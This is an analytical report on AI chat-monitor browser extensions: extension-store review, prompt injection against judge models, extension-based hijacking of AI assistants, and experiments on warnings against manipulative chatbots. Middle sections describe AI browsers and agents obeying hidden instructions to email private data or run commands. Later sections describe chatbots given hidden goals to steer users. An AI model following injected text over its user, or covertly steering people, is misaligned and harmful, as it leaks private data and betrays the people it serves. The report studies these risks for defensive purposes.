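Mozilla has made the most useful recent change for people choosing a monitor. Since November 3, 2025, new Firefox extensions have had to declare what data they send off the device, and Firefox shows the declaration during installation. Chrome's install prompt doesn't include one.

According to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*, Firefox also shows any required data types that an update adds. If a local monitor started relaying chats and its publisher declared this honestly, existing users would find out.

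There are three weaknesses:

- **Older extensions are exempt.** Mozilla's *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025) promised to extend the requirement to all extensions in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, Mozilla's guide still exempted those created before November 2025.
- **The categories overlap.** A chat with an AI could count as "personal communications", which include chat messages, or as "website content", which includes any text on a page. Only website content is eligible for implicit consent, where the publisher infers agreement from what the user does. A publisher who wanted to ask less of users would have a reason to choose that label.
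- **Publishers write the declarations.** They can be false, as the PromptSnatcher case showed.

Google can remove an extension whose declarations contradict its privacy policy or its behavior. A reviewer can find contradictions between the declarations and the policy just by reading both, which would have been enough to raise questions about Urban VPN.

### The "Featured" badge

Users often rely on the "Featured" badge when choosing an extension. Urban VPN Proxy had the badge on Chrome while it was copying chats. By January 2026, Google's policies listed VPNs among the products it doesn't feature, although such a restriction may not always have applied to the badge.

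In August 2026, Google announced that it would end the badge later that year. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, says the badge has become a less meaningful sign of quality because review standards have risen across the store, but offers no measurements to support this. Google now wants developers to treat the star rating as the strongest signal, and will give recent reviews more weight.

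User ratings are a poor substitute for store review where privacy is concerned. Google says in *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* that it doesn't verify the authenticity of ratings. Seetharam and colleagues suspected that the email assistant Supersonic AI got its perfect five-star rating from fake reviews. Even honest reviewers can only rate what they notice, and few would notice an extension copying their chats.

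Microsoft is keeping its own badge for Edge extensions. It bases the badge on more than 60 signals and now updates it every 15 days, so an extension that changes for the worse could lose its badge fairly quickly. Much of the evaluation is automated.

### What happens after a violation

Google also reviews published extensions periodically, and sometimes after users report a problem. If it finds a violation, the effect on people who already have the extension depends on how serious Google thinks the violation is.

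| Google's verdict | In the Chrome store | In existing users' browsers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | Stays listed while the publisher fixes it, typically within 7 to 30 days | No change and no notice |
| More serious violation | Removed immediately | Keeps running; if the problem remains after several weeks, Chrome disables it and tells the user, who can turn it back on |
| Malware or another extreme violation | Removed immediately | Chrome disables it, says it contained malware and doesn't let the user turn it back on |

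A monitor that secretly sold chats could fall into either of the last two rows. If Google treated it as an ordinary policy violation, the monitor could keep copying chats for weeks after it was removed from the store, so waiting for a warning from Chrome may not protect users.

Mozilla can block one version of an extension or every version. It may give the developer time to fix the problem, but it can act immediately if the violation looks intentional. Its rules also cover extensions that people install from outside its store, and the *Firefox Add-on Distribution Agreement* requires these to carry Mozilla's digital signature too. Microsoft immediately suspends the account of a publisher whose extension contains malware.

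### How well Chrome's review worked from 2020 to 2024

The best evidence on Chrome's review comes from *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024). The researchers checked the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions, along with Google's removal labels, which distinguish malware, policy violations and minor policy violations from extensions that publishers withdrew. By March 2024, 52% of the extensions had left the store. Google had taken down 79% of those, or about 150,000.

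To find violators that Google had missed, the researchers looked for extensions that resembled the ones it had removed. Their program, SimExt, recorded each extension's manifest settings and the browser functions that its code used, which it found by reading the code and running it in a simulated environment. SimExt wrote these results as text, which a language model converted into 768 numbers, so that similar extensions got similar numbers. The program then grouped extensions whose numbers were close. If Google had removed any member of a group, the researchers treated the others as suspects.

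They found 6,444 such groups, containing 100,957 extensions. Google had removed 72% of these extensions and publishers had withdrawn 11%. The remaining 17,021 were still in the store.

Moreno and colleagues also report that 86% of the suspected violators were near copies of extensions Google had already removed. That figure covers all 100,957 extensions, including those Google caught, not just the 17,021. The researchers conclude that Google doesn't learn enough from its removals. This is plausible, but they counted extensions that appeared later than the first removed member of each group, and it is unclear from the paper whether "later" means after that extension was removed or only after it was published. If it means after publication, Google might not yet have known there was anything to block.

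Google was slow to remove extensions. Of those it took down, 59% had been in the store for more than a year and only 13% for less than a month. The median time to removal was 282 days for malware, 443 for minor violations and 743 for other policy violations. The figures for policy violations probably overstate the delay. In June 2021, Google banned publishers from flooding the store with near-identical wallpaper extensions, which were very common in the sample. A wallpaper extension released in 2019 and removed in 2022 would count as a three-year delay, although the explicit ban had existed for only about a year.

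### Why "suspected" does not mean "confirmed"

SimExt makes mistakes. The researchers tested it on 110 pairs of similar extensions and 110 pairs of different ones. Their accuracy figures imply that it failed to group 22 of the similar pairs and wrongly grouped 15 of the different ones. The test may have been somewhat too easy, because the researchers had used SimExt's own output to help find the similar pairs. SimExt has particular trouble with very simple extensions, which it tends to group together regardless of what they do.

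The researchers examined the 65 largest groups, where about 2,400 suspects were still listed. Roughly 1,500 of these were kiosk apps, old Chrome apps, repackaged Android apps or joke extensions that replace words on web pages. The researchers say they would need to inspect these further to tell whether they break the rules. Most of the other extensions in the large groups, including those already removed, were wallpapers for new tabs. Half of the 17,021 suspects had 17 users or fewer, but a few very popular ones brought the total to 172 million users.

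The number of confirmed violations is therefore much smaller. Moreno and colleagues checked 180 by hand and reported them to Google. These included 23 empty extensions published from Google's corporate accounts, and those 23 disappeared from the store shortly afterwards. Google had not officially responded by the time the researchers finished the paper.

The study also has evidence in Google's favor. The researchers looked up the 5,647 extensions that Google had labeled as malware in VirusTotal, a service that combines many companies' virus scanners. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and its scanners flagged only 83. Google was catching malware that the rest of the security industry mostly hadn't examined. Some of it was clearly harmful, including twelve extensions that sent every web address US users visited to an outside server and four that stole Facebook login tokens. But when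 the researchers inspected 90 popular extensions that Google had labeled as malware and VirusTotal had no record of, they couldn't see why Google had labeled 29 of them that way.

Researchers found that Chrome did not remotely disable an extension if its publisher withdrew it from the store before Google labeled it as malware. The extension kept running in users' browsers. A publisher that harvested chats and expected to be caught could therefore keep its existing users by leaving the store first. For this reason, it would be useful to know whether Google or the publisher took down Urban VPN's extensions in December 2025.

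### Evidence since 2024

There appears to be no newer study of the same kind. Harmful extensions were still passing Chrome's review in 2025. Seetharam and colleagues found 154 malicious extensions among that year's AI-themed releases. That number isn't enough to judge whether review has improved, because nobody outside Google knows how many similar extensions it rejected.

Google has since made mass copying harder. In August 2026, it limited how many extensions each publisher can publish, with a default of two. In the 65 largest groups that Moreno and colleagues examined, about 6,200 publishers had released 44,000 extensions, or seven each on average. The limit doesn't affect extensions already published, and publishers can ask for a higher one. Bay presents the limit as a way to maintain quality and handle the rise in submissions, and doesn't mention the study. The limit would do little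 to stop a publisher who harvests chats through a single popular extension.

### Why monitors are hard to review

Store reviewers can't inspect a publisher's server, so they can't see what happens to chat text sent there. Suppose two publishers submit AI monitors with identical code, which sends each turn of a chat to the publisher's server and displays the warning that comes back. One publisher deletes the text once it has the warning, while the other keeps a copy and sells it. A reviewer could read every line of both packages, run them and record their traffic without finding any difference.

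Even specialists have trouble telling harmful extensions from honest ones by their traffic. Seetharam and colleagues classed Supersonic AI as malicious largely because it sent users' emails to a server they considered "untrusted". But an honest assistant that wrote replies and summaries on its own server would send the same text, so the traffic they recorded can't show whether the publisher was malicious, though they may have been right. The extension was still in the Chrome store when they wrote, and a reviewer there would have struggled to justify removing it on that evidence.

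Testing an extension can also miss harmful behavior. The twelve extensions that collected browsing addresses first checked the user's country, so a reviewer outside the United States would have seen nothing wrong. A monitor's server could similarly treat suspected reviewers differently, for instance by having their extensions send only the newest turn.

Review can still catch a monitor that does more than its publisher admits. By checking the code or traffic, a reviewer may find that it copies chats while the user has it switched off, reads sites missing from its description, or sends text to an advertising company. Urban VPN's extension copied chats even when users had it switched off, so a careful reviewer could have caught it.

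Most of the promises that matter to a monitor's users concern what the publisher does with their chats after collecting them. For example, Limited Use would probably forbid a publisher from accepting OpenRouter's discount for sharing chats, since a monitor doesn't need to share them to work. But if the publisher accepted the discount anyway, the extension wouldn't change, so Google would have to trust the publisher's assurance that it was complying unless a leak, an insider or a regulator with access to the company's records showed otherwise.

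## Can prompt injection reach the monitor, or pass through it?

Prompt injection can reach any monitor that passes chats to a judge model, because language models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. The harm depends mainly on what the monitor can do with the judge's output. A monitor that only shows one of a few fixed labels might miss a problem, while one that can send email might send the user's private chats to a stranger.

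### Why a judge model is exposed

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) compares prompt injection to older software attacks in which an outsider who supplies data can slip in a command. Model companies train their models to resist this by following an "instruction hierarchy". The model gives the most authority to the developer's instructions, which arrive in a system message, and less to user messages and material from tools, such as search results. This training lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the hierarchy.

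Chats are hard for a judge to handle because even harmless ones are full of instructions. For example, "Answer in one word" is an instruction to the chatbot, and the judge has to read it without following it. A developer can't filter out everything phrased as a command, since that would delete much of the user's side of the chat.

A stranger's text can reach the judge in pasted or quoted material, including parts the user never noticed. A reply that quotes nothing can also contain hostile text, because a chatbot that has followed a page's hidden instructions may write whatever those instructions specify.

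Monitors that read the screen have some accidental protection against prompt injection. If the chatbot consulted a web page without quoting it, the page's text never reaches the judge, and an uploaded file may appear only as a file name. But the judge also doesn't receive any hidden text in those sources that misled the chatbot.

An attacker has little reason to write text for a monitor with 74 users, but the judge will still process hostile text written for chatbots or AI browsers. Often such text would have no effect on the judge, or would only break the format of its answer. If the format breaks, the monitor should show the user that the check failed, because a user who sees no warning will probably assume the reply was fine.

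### What a hijacked judge could do

If a monitor shows only a label, a successful injection makes that label wrong. A missed warning leaves the user about as exposed as they would be without the monitor, except that they may trust the chatbot more. False alarms can be worse when the label goes to someone else. A parent who receives a false self-harm alert may act on it before asking the child.

A monitor that displays text written by the judge can also show users a lure, such as a link to a fake login page. People might trust that link more than one from the chatbot, since they installed the monitor for their safety. AI assistants built into browsers have already had this problem. The security company Cato Networks found that hostile instructions in a link to a genuine website could make Gemini, Copilot and Comet display false information, without the attacker having to break into the website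 (Ynetnews, *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites*).

Formatted text can also leak data. When a browser loads an image, it sends a request to the image's address, and that address can contain words from the chat. A monitor that displays images chosen by the judge could therefore leak text without the user clicking anything.

The most serious harm comes from monitors with tools or access to accounts. In 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Perplexity's AI browser Comet by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment and asking Comet to summarize the page. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* reports that Comet went to the user's email and sent messages to an outside server.

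A year later, the problem was still widespread. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack. CTech reports that some vendors issued fixes, while others argued their products were working as intended.

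Memory adds a further risk by putting text from different places side by side. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks that leaked data between sites because AI browsers didn't keep the sites apart well enough. University of Washington researchers found weaknesses of this kind in four of seven AI browsers, according to Mugglehead's *Agentic AI browsers create new cybersecurity risks*. A monitor that keeps notes on earlier chats has a similar weakness, since a hostile email pasted today could expose what the user wrote last month.

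### Two monitors and one hostile email

Suppose a woman pastes an email from someone claiming to be a landlord into ChatGPT and asks whether to pay the deposit. The email is a scam and contains hidden text aimed at AI tools. ChatGPT tells her the request looks normal. Two weeks earlier, she had asked it about her epilepsy diagnosis.

Suppose she uses a very limited monitor that sends the judge only the newest turn, accepts one of five labels in return, and displays a notice the publisher wrote in advance. If the injection works, the judge returns "no problem" and she misses a warning that might have saved her deposit. The scammer learns nothing about her epilepsy, because the judge never received that chat.

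Even a judge fully under the scammer's control could reveal very little through this monitor. A choice among five labels carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so 20 turns carry about 46 bits, less than six ordinary characters. The labels also go to her browser, not to the scammer. These limits hold only if the extension's own code rejects any output that isn't one of the five labels.

A monitor might also keep notes on her earlier chats, explain its verdicts in formatted text, and have access to her email so that it can send her sister a weekly summary. If the same injection works, she might see only a reassuring verdict while the judge emails the epilepsy notes to the scammer or saves the scammer's instructions in its own notes, where they could affect later chats. The judge could also show her a "verify this landlord" link to a fake payment page.

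The second monitor's notes could help it detect that she is relying on the chatbot more each week, which the first would miss. But each ability that makes the second monitor more useful also gives a hijacked judge more ways to do harm.

### Measurements from website chatbots

Kaya and colleagues studied a similar arrangement, in which a small developer combines its own instructions with other people's text and sends both to a commercial model. They examined 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made packages for adding a chatbot to a website, and found them on 10,417 websites.

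Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, sent the chat history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had been changed. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, including, in most cases, messages that seemed to come from the developer. The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the chatbot's confidential instructions worked 1% of the time, but forging messages to get them worked about 55%.

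A monitor that doesn't properly check the messages it receives from the chat page has a similar weakness, as noted earlier.

Fifteen plugins also collected website text without separating the owner's words from visitors'. Of 100 randomly chosen online shops with working chatbots, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments, and 13 of those had chatbots that could repeat details from them. This 13% is the share of shops that were exposed, whether or not anyone attacked them. It isn't a good estimate for monitors, because their exposure depends on how often users paste or look up other people's text.

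The researchers then built a simulated shop chatbot and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one experiment, they planted hostile text in the web content the chatbot retrieved and sent this content to the model in different types of message. They ran each combination ten times. The table shows the totals for some of the models over three versions of the chatbot's instructions and two ways of formatting the retrieved text.

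| Models | Successful attacks, content in a user message | Successful attacks, content marked as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Five OpenAI models | 80 of 300 (27%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Three Anthropic models | 5 of 180 (3%) | 2 of 180 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 of 60 (8%) | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 of 60 (100%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Marking the content as tool output lowered the success rate in every row. A monitor's developer could mark chats the same way, although putting the chat in a user message is simpler and so probably more common. The choice of model mattered even more, and a newer model wasn't always safer. Users usually can't see which model a monitor uses or how it passes the chat to that model.

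Another experiment tested what visitors could do with their own messages. Once the chatbot's instructions ruled out unrelated tasks, visitors who didn't forge messages could no longer get it to write computer code. But when the chatbot could send notifications through Slack, a workplace messaging service, visitors managed to misuse that tool with ordinary messages in about 37% of attempts, and stricter instructions made almost no difference. The rate was 100% for the Google models and at most 2% for the OpenAI ones. This is fairly good evidence that developers should limit what a judge can do rather than rely on carefully worded instructions.

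The exact rates don't apply to a monitor in late 2026. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. But the researchers deliberately used simple attacks, and a determined attacker could adapt.

The attacker's goal also differs. A shop chatbot's instructions can forbid writing code, which is clearly outside its job, but a judge's instructions can't forbid returning "no problem" because that is part of its job. An attacker might therefore find it easier to change a judge's verdict than a chatbot's task, though the plugin study didn't test this.

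The developer of the most popular plugin fixed the forged-history flaw after the researchers reported it. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected an attack. Most of the plugins that collected website text didn't show their owners the text the model had received, which makes attacks hard to investigate. A monitor's publisher that deletes chats immediately protects its users' privacy but may be unable to find out why the judge gave a wrong verdict.

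### When an extension changes what the user sees

An extension can also interfere with a conversation directly, without prompt injection. A monitor can change the pages it reads, so an attacker who controlled it could edit the chatbot's replies. Another extension with access to the same page could delete or imitate the monitor's warnings.

*Beware EviLLM* tested whether people would notice such changes. Its two attacks could put 13 classes of security flaw into code that people requested from ChatGPT. One attack changed the user's saved preferences, which required access to their ChatGPT account. The other used a browser extension with the modest permissions described earlier, including clipboard access.

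In the user study, seven of eight participants missed the flaws from the first attack, and ten of 13 missed those from the extension. All the participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity, so ordinary users would probably do no better. But the groups were very small, and with only 13 people, the true share who would miss the extension's flaws could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to 95%. Programmers also miss flaws that nobody planted, so the attack doesn't explain all of these failures.

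An AI monitor might not help here, even with a judge that is good at reviewing code, because the code the judge reviews may differ from the code the user runs. If the monitor copies replies from network traffic, it may check the original code while the user sees an altered version on the page. If it reads the page, it may see that alteration but would miss a change made in the clipboard.

### When an extension controls an AI assistant

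BragJack, which the security company Forever Security made public in September 2026, attacks the AI assistants themselves. Company researcher Gal Weizman showed that one extension could take control of assistants in five browser products, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). The victim must already have the attacker's extension installed.

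Each assistant has a component in the browser that accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com. The extension changed that page and used it to send its own commands. It needed permission to change web pages and to alter the browser's network traffic, both common permissions for ad blockers. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to hide instructions in other text and hope that the model follows them.

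| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty paid to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Read files, take screenshots, see browsing history, control the assistant | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the assistant | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the assistant | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the assistant | $600 |

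Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, while the Edge flaw received 4.2. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions bounties but no patches from the other three vendors. The findings about their products come from Forever Security's own account. All five were demonstrations, and The Hacker News reports no attacks on real users.

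A monitor that covers Gemini or Perplexity already has permission to change the page that Chrome's or Comet's assistant trusted. It would rarely have a good reason to alter network traffic, so a request for permission to do so should make users suspicious.

Other attacks needed less access. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* describes how any other extension could hijack Claude's. According to the newsletter post *open sesame*, which appears to describe the same flaw, an extension with no declared permissions could make Claude share a file from Google Drive or summarize private Gmail messages. Anthropic released a patch on May 6, 2026, but LayerX researchers found within three hours that it was incomplete.

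The closest match to a monitor's access is a flaw in Claude Dispatch that Weizman described in *ThisBash Escape* in November 2026. Dispatch let people send tasks from their phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an AI agent that can run commands on their computer. Any extension that could control claude.ai could also send tasks, which appeared to come from the user. In the demonstration, Claude did not comply immediately, but it then installed a package that opened the computer's calculator. The extension could also reach Claude Desktop on a different computer if it was signed in to the same account.

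A monitor for Claude needs access to claude.ai, so an attacker who took one over could have used this flaw without asking for new permissions. Weizman reported the flaw in May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they also let the website direct an agent on the user's computer. People who haven't connected the chatbot to such an agent don't face this risk.

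## How much do users gain from an outside monitor?

In experiments, live warnings from a second AI can cut a manipulative chatbot's influence by half or more. The warnings can also turn people against good advice, so the overall gain depends on how often chatbots manipulate their users, which nobody knows. These results all come from single sessions in settings that researchers built. No study appears to have tested whether an installed monitor protects people in daily use.

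### The LLM Wardens experiment

The most informative experiment is in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which tested a judge model called a warden. The warden reads the whole conversation after each of the chatbot's messages. If it detects manipulation, it sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with one suggested action. It can't block or edit the chatbot's messages.

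The 120 participants each made four decisions with a chatbot's help, and some had a warden throughout. The chatbot was honest in two of the decisions and had a hidden goal in the other two, picked at random, such as getting the user to hire the weaker of two candidates. The manipulative chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model.

Users without a warden chose the option the manipulative chatbot was pushing 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for users with one. Some users would presumably have chosen that option without the chatbot's influence, so even a perfect warden might not reduce the rate to zero.

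| Decision | What the manipulative chatbot pushed for | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did when the chatbot was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | Made some users too cautious |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Led users to offer narrower access |
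| Pitching a strategy to a board | A bold plan with a worse likely payoff | 38 points | Moved users toward the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The researchers had predicted that the warden would help in all four scenarios, and the prediction held in three. In the fourth, hiring, the p-value was .0985, above the usual cutoff of .05. With only about 60 manipulative conversations per scenario, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Hiring may also be harder for any monitor, because honest and dishonest advisers will both raise doubts about a candidate. By contrast, an assistant that asks for someone's whole home folder to build a simple website looks suspicious straight away.

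It isn't clear why the warden worked. Users may have learned something from its notes, or just having a warden may have made them warier. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test a dummy warden that sent vague or random notes, which would have helped separate these explanations.

### The cost with honest chatbots

The warden also lowered the success rate of honest chatbots by an average of 8.6 percentage points. An honest chatbot succeeded when the user made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. In the investment task, for example, the warden treated an honest broker's emphasis on the best fund as a possible attempt to steer the user.

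This average is imprecise because the study had about 240 honest conversations in total. Chance alone could have moved it by around ten points in either direction, so the true figure might be close to zero or twice as high.

Users probably couldn't tell when a warning had misled them. They rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for reliability before the researchers revealed which chatbots had been honest. People who install a monitor at home are never told this, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the monitor's warnings are right.

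### Results from simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with a language model in the user's place, across 14 scenarios that included voting and access to classified files. A warden cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also lowered honest agents' success rate by 14.8 points, a worse trade-off than in the study with people.

A warden could be less capable than the manipulator and still help. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against wardens no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% against wardens that matched the manipulator. In a separate comparison, one of the best wardens was Gemma 3 4B, which might suit local analysis because it is small enough to run on many laptops.

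Explanations seemed to matter, since manipulators' success was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk than when it could explain the problem. Telling the simulated user to be skeptical worked better than some wardens but worse than several others. That instruction requires no second model and no access to the conversation.

The simulations are a poor guide to how much people would benefit. In most scenarios the two studies shared, simulated users followed the warden's advice against a manipulator much more closely than people did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are swayed.

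### When the warnings are worth it

The results of the study with people allow a rough break-even calculation. Let m be the share of a user's chats in which the chatbot is manipulative. The warden prevents a bad decision in 35.0% of those chats and causes one in 8.6% of the others. If both errors cost the same, the warnings pay only when

35.0m > 8.6(1 − m)

which means that m must be above 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. Few people would keep using a chatbot that manipulated them in a fifth of their chats, at least if they knew about it.

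But being manipulated may well be the more harmful error, since someone who hands over access to all their files could lose far more than someone who turns down a reasonable request. If manipulation does k times as much harm as a mistake caused by a false alarm, the threshold becomes m > 8.6/(35.0k + 8.6).

| Cost of being manipulated, compared with a false-alarm mistake | Break-even share of manipulative chats, study with people | Break-even share, simulations |
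|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times as much | 0.25% | 0.66% |

If 5% of 1,000 chats are manipulative, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cause about 82. Users would be worse off overall if the two kinds of mistake were equally serious, but better off if manipulation were ten times as harmful.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

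- **Each chat involves a decision like those in the study.** Many chats don't, so m is better read as the share of such decisions in which the chatbot is manipulative.
- **Real manipulation is as forceful as in the study.** A chatbot that merely flatters its users probably changes fewer decisions, which leaves the warden less to prevent.
- **Every lost success with an honest chatbot is a real mistake.** This is too harsh on the warden, since people who offered the coding assistant a few files instead of a folder may have lost very little.
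- **People respond to warnings in the same way however often the warnings are wrong.** If most warnings were false, users would probably start to ignore them, which would reduce both the benefit and the cost.
- **The monitor itself costs nothing.** In reality it takes time and money, and it may relay private text.

The last assumption matters most for a monitor that relays every chat. Suppose a user would accept a 10% chance of a false-alarm mistake to keep a chat private, and manipulation is ten times as harmful as such a mistake. The threshold would then rise from 2.4% to 5.2%.

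There is no good estimate of m for ordinary use. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites DarkBench, a benchmark in which roughly half of conversations across 14 models contained manipulative patterns. That figure can't be used as the share of chats in which a chatbot works toward a hidden goal, because the conversations were tests and the patterns included milder behavior such as flattery and favoring a brand.

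### DISARM and its perfect detector

A larger study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), reported a more impressive result. In it, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful goal. After the third reply, an interface called DISARM showed 238 of them a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labeled manipulative replies, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it.

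Participants rated a belief about their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 for those without it.

However, DISARM didn't have to detect anything, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. An installed monitor has no access to such a plan and has to infer what the chatbot is doing from the text of the conversation.

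Smith and colleagues tried to build a real detector, but it performed poorly. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by tactic, and a language model then labeled the same replies. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at most 0.106 between the model and the researchers, and only 0.352 to 0.486 between the researchers themselves. If trained people disagree this much about which tactic a reply contains, a monitor's confident labels are probably less reliable than they appear.

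The 78% is therefore best read as an estimate of what detailed warnings could achieve with perfect detection. The warden's task was more realistic because it saw only the conversation, but it was also easier because the warden could warn that something was wrong without naming the exact tactic.

DISARM's study had no honest chatbot either. Every participant talked to the manipulative one, so making them more suspicious was always right. The results therefore can't show how often the interface would discourage people from following good advice, or support a break-even calculation like the one for the warden.

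The measure may also slightly overstate DISARM's benefit, because people who have just learned that a chatbot could be manipulative may not want to admit that it changed their minds. Participants received the notice, labels and explanations together, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the notice, which would require far less analysis of the chat if used alone.

### Live warnings, briefings and banners

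AI Watchdog is closer to a real monitor because it used a working detector during live conversations. However, it was a web page that the researchers built, with the detector on their server, rather than an extension that people installed.

In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to contain a manipulative pattern, such as praising one hotel much more warmly than another. When the detector found one, a cartoon dog barked and showed a short prompt to reconsider. The researchers compared two versions of this warning with two kinds of advance briefing, which didn't require access to the chat.

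| What participants received | Does it need to read the chat? | How often they followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | No | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | No | 59.3% |
| A live warning they could dismiss | Yes | 53.7% |
| A live warning they had to answer in writing | Yes | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning was significantly better than no help. Its benefit was clearest with the hotels, where half of the people without any help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the warning.

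The results don't show that a monitor is better than a briefing. Each group had only 30 people, so the gap of about six points between the dismissable warning and the briefings could easily be due to chance. The comparison matters for privacy because a briefing doesn't give anyone a copy of the user's chats.

Following the chatbot's steer wasn't always a mistake, either. In some of the scripted replies, the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion that could have been sensible. A user who rejected the suggestion because of the compliment didn't necessarily gain anything.

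The detector was wrong fairly often. In the group with dismissable warnings, it caught an average of almost nine of the ten scripted patterns but also raised four false alarms on the 18 other replies. Judged against the script, about a third of its alarms were false. If only one reply in 20 were manipulative and the detector were equally accurate, about five in six alarms would be false. People who use a monitor every day might soon stop reading its warnings.

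Users also may not notice a monitor's benefits. Participants could flag replies they thought were manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. The dismissable warning changed participants' choices, but they didn't report being more aware of manipulation.

A much larger experiment with fixed banners had the opposite result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

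Both banners made people trust the chatbot less, but neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The estimated effects on those two outcomes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though the margins of error don't rule out a benefit of up to about a fifth.

Even if users of a monitor that looks for flattery say they have become more critical of their chatbot, the chatbot may still influence them just as much. The result doesn't apply directly to Safety Nudges, whose notices respond to particular replies, but it means the tool's makers would need to measure users' behavior as well as their opinions of the chatbot.

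### What researchers learn

People can also benefit indirectly from monitors that show researchers how chatbots perform in ordinary use. *MonitrLLM* describes a two-week pilot in which 26 students sent 206 reports on their ChatGPT conversations. Along with the transcript, the students could describe what they had wanted and how well the conversation had gone.

The developers analyzed the 194 reports whose share links still worked. The students rated these conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but the developers classified 45 of them (23.1%) as failures, counting a failure only when the student's own rating or notes indicated one. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate, but rated the conversation 4 out of 5, so a company that looked only at the rating would have counted it as a success.

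Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A long conversation may therefore indicate a problem, although a company might interpret it as user interest.

The 23.1% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because the students chose which conversations to report and couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. The most common problem was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the request, so the pilot provides little evidence about manipulation. The direct reward for the students was also small, a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards.

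ShareLM, another browser plugin, lets people review their chats and donate them to a public research collection. According to *MonitrLLM*, such collections cover far more conversations but usually lack users' own accounts of what they were trying to do.

### Facebook and the Ad Observer

A platform can shut down this kind of research and may cite privacy as the reason. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to help the researchers study political ads on Facebook.

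Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, made the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark wrote that the extension collected usernames, ads and links to users' profiles, including data about people who hadn't installed it or agreed to the collection, and accused the researchers of programming it to evade Facebook's detection systems. Facebook had warned them in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and sent a formal letter that October. It later offered them its own data on how advertisers had targeted ads in the 2020 US elections, but they declined.

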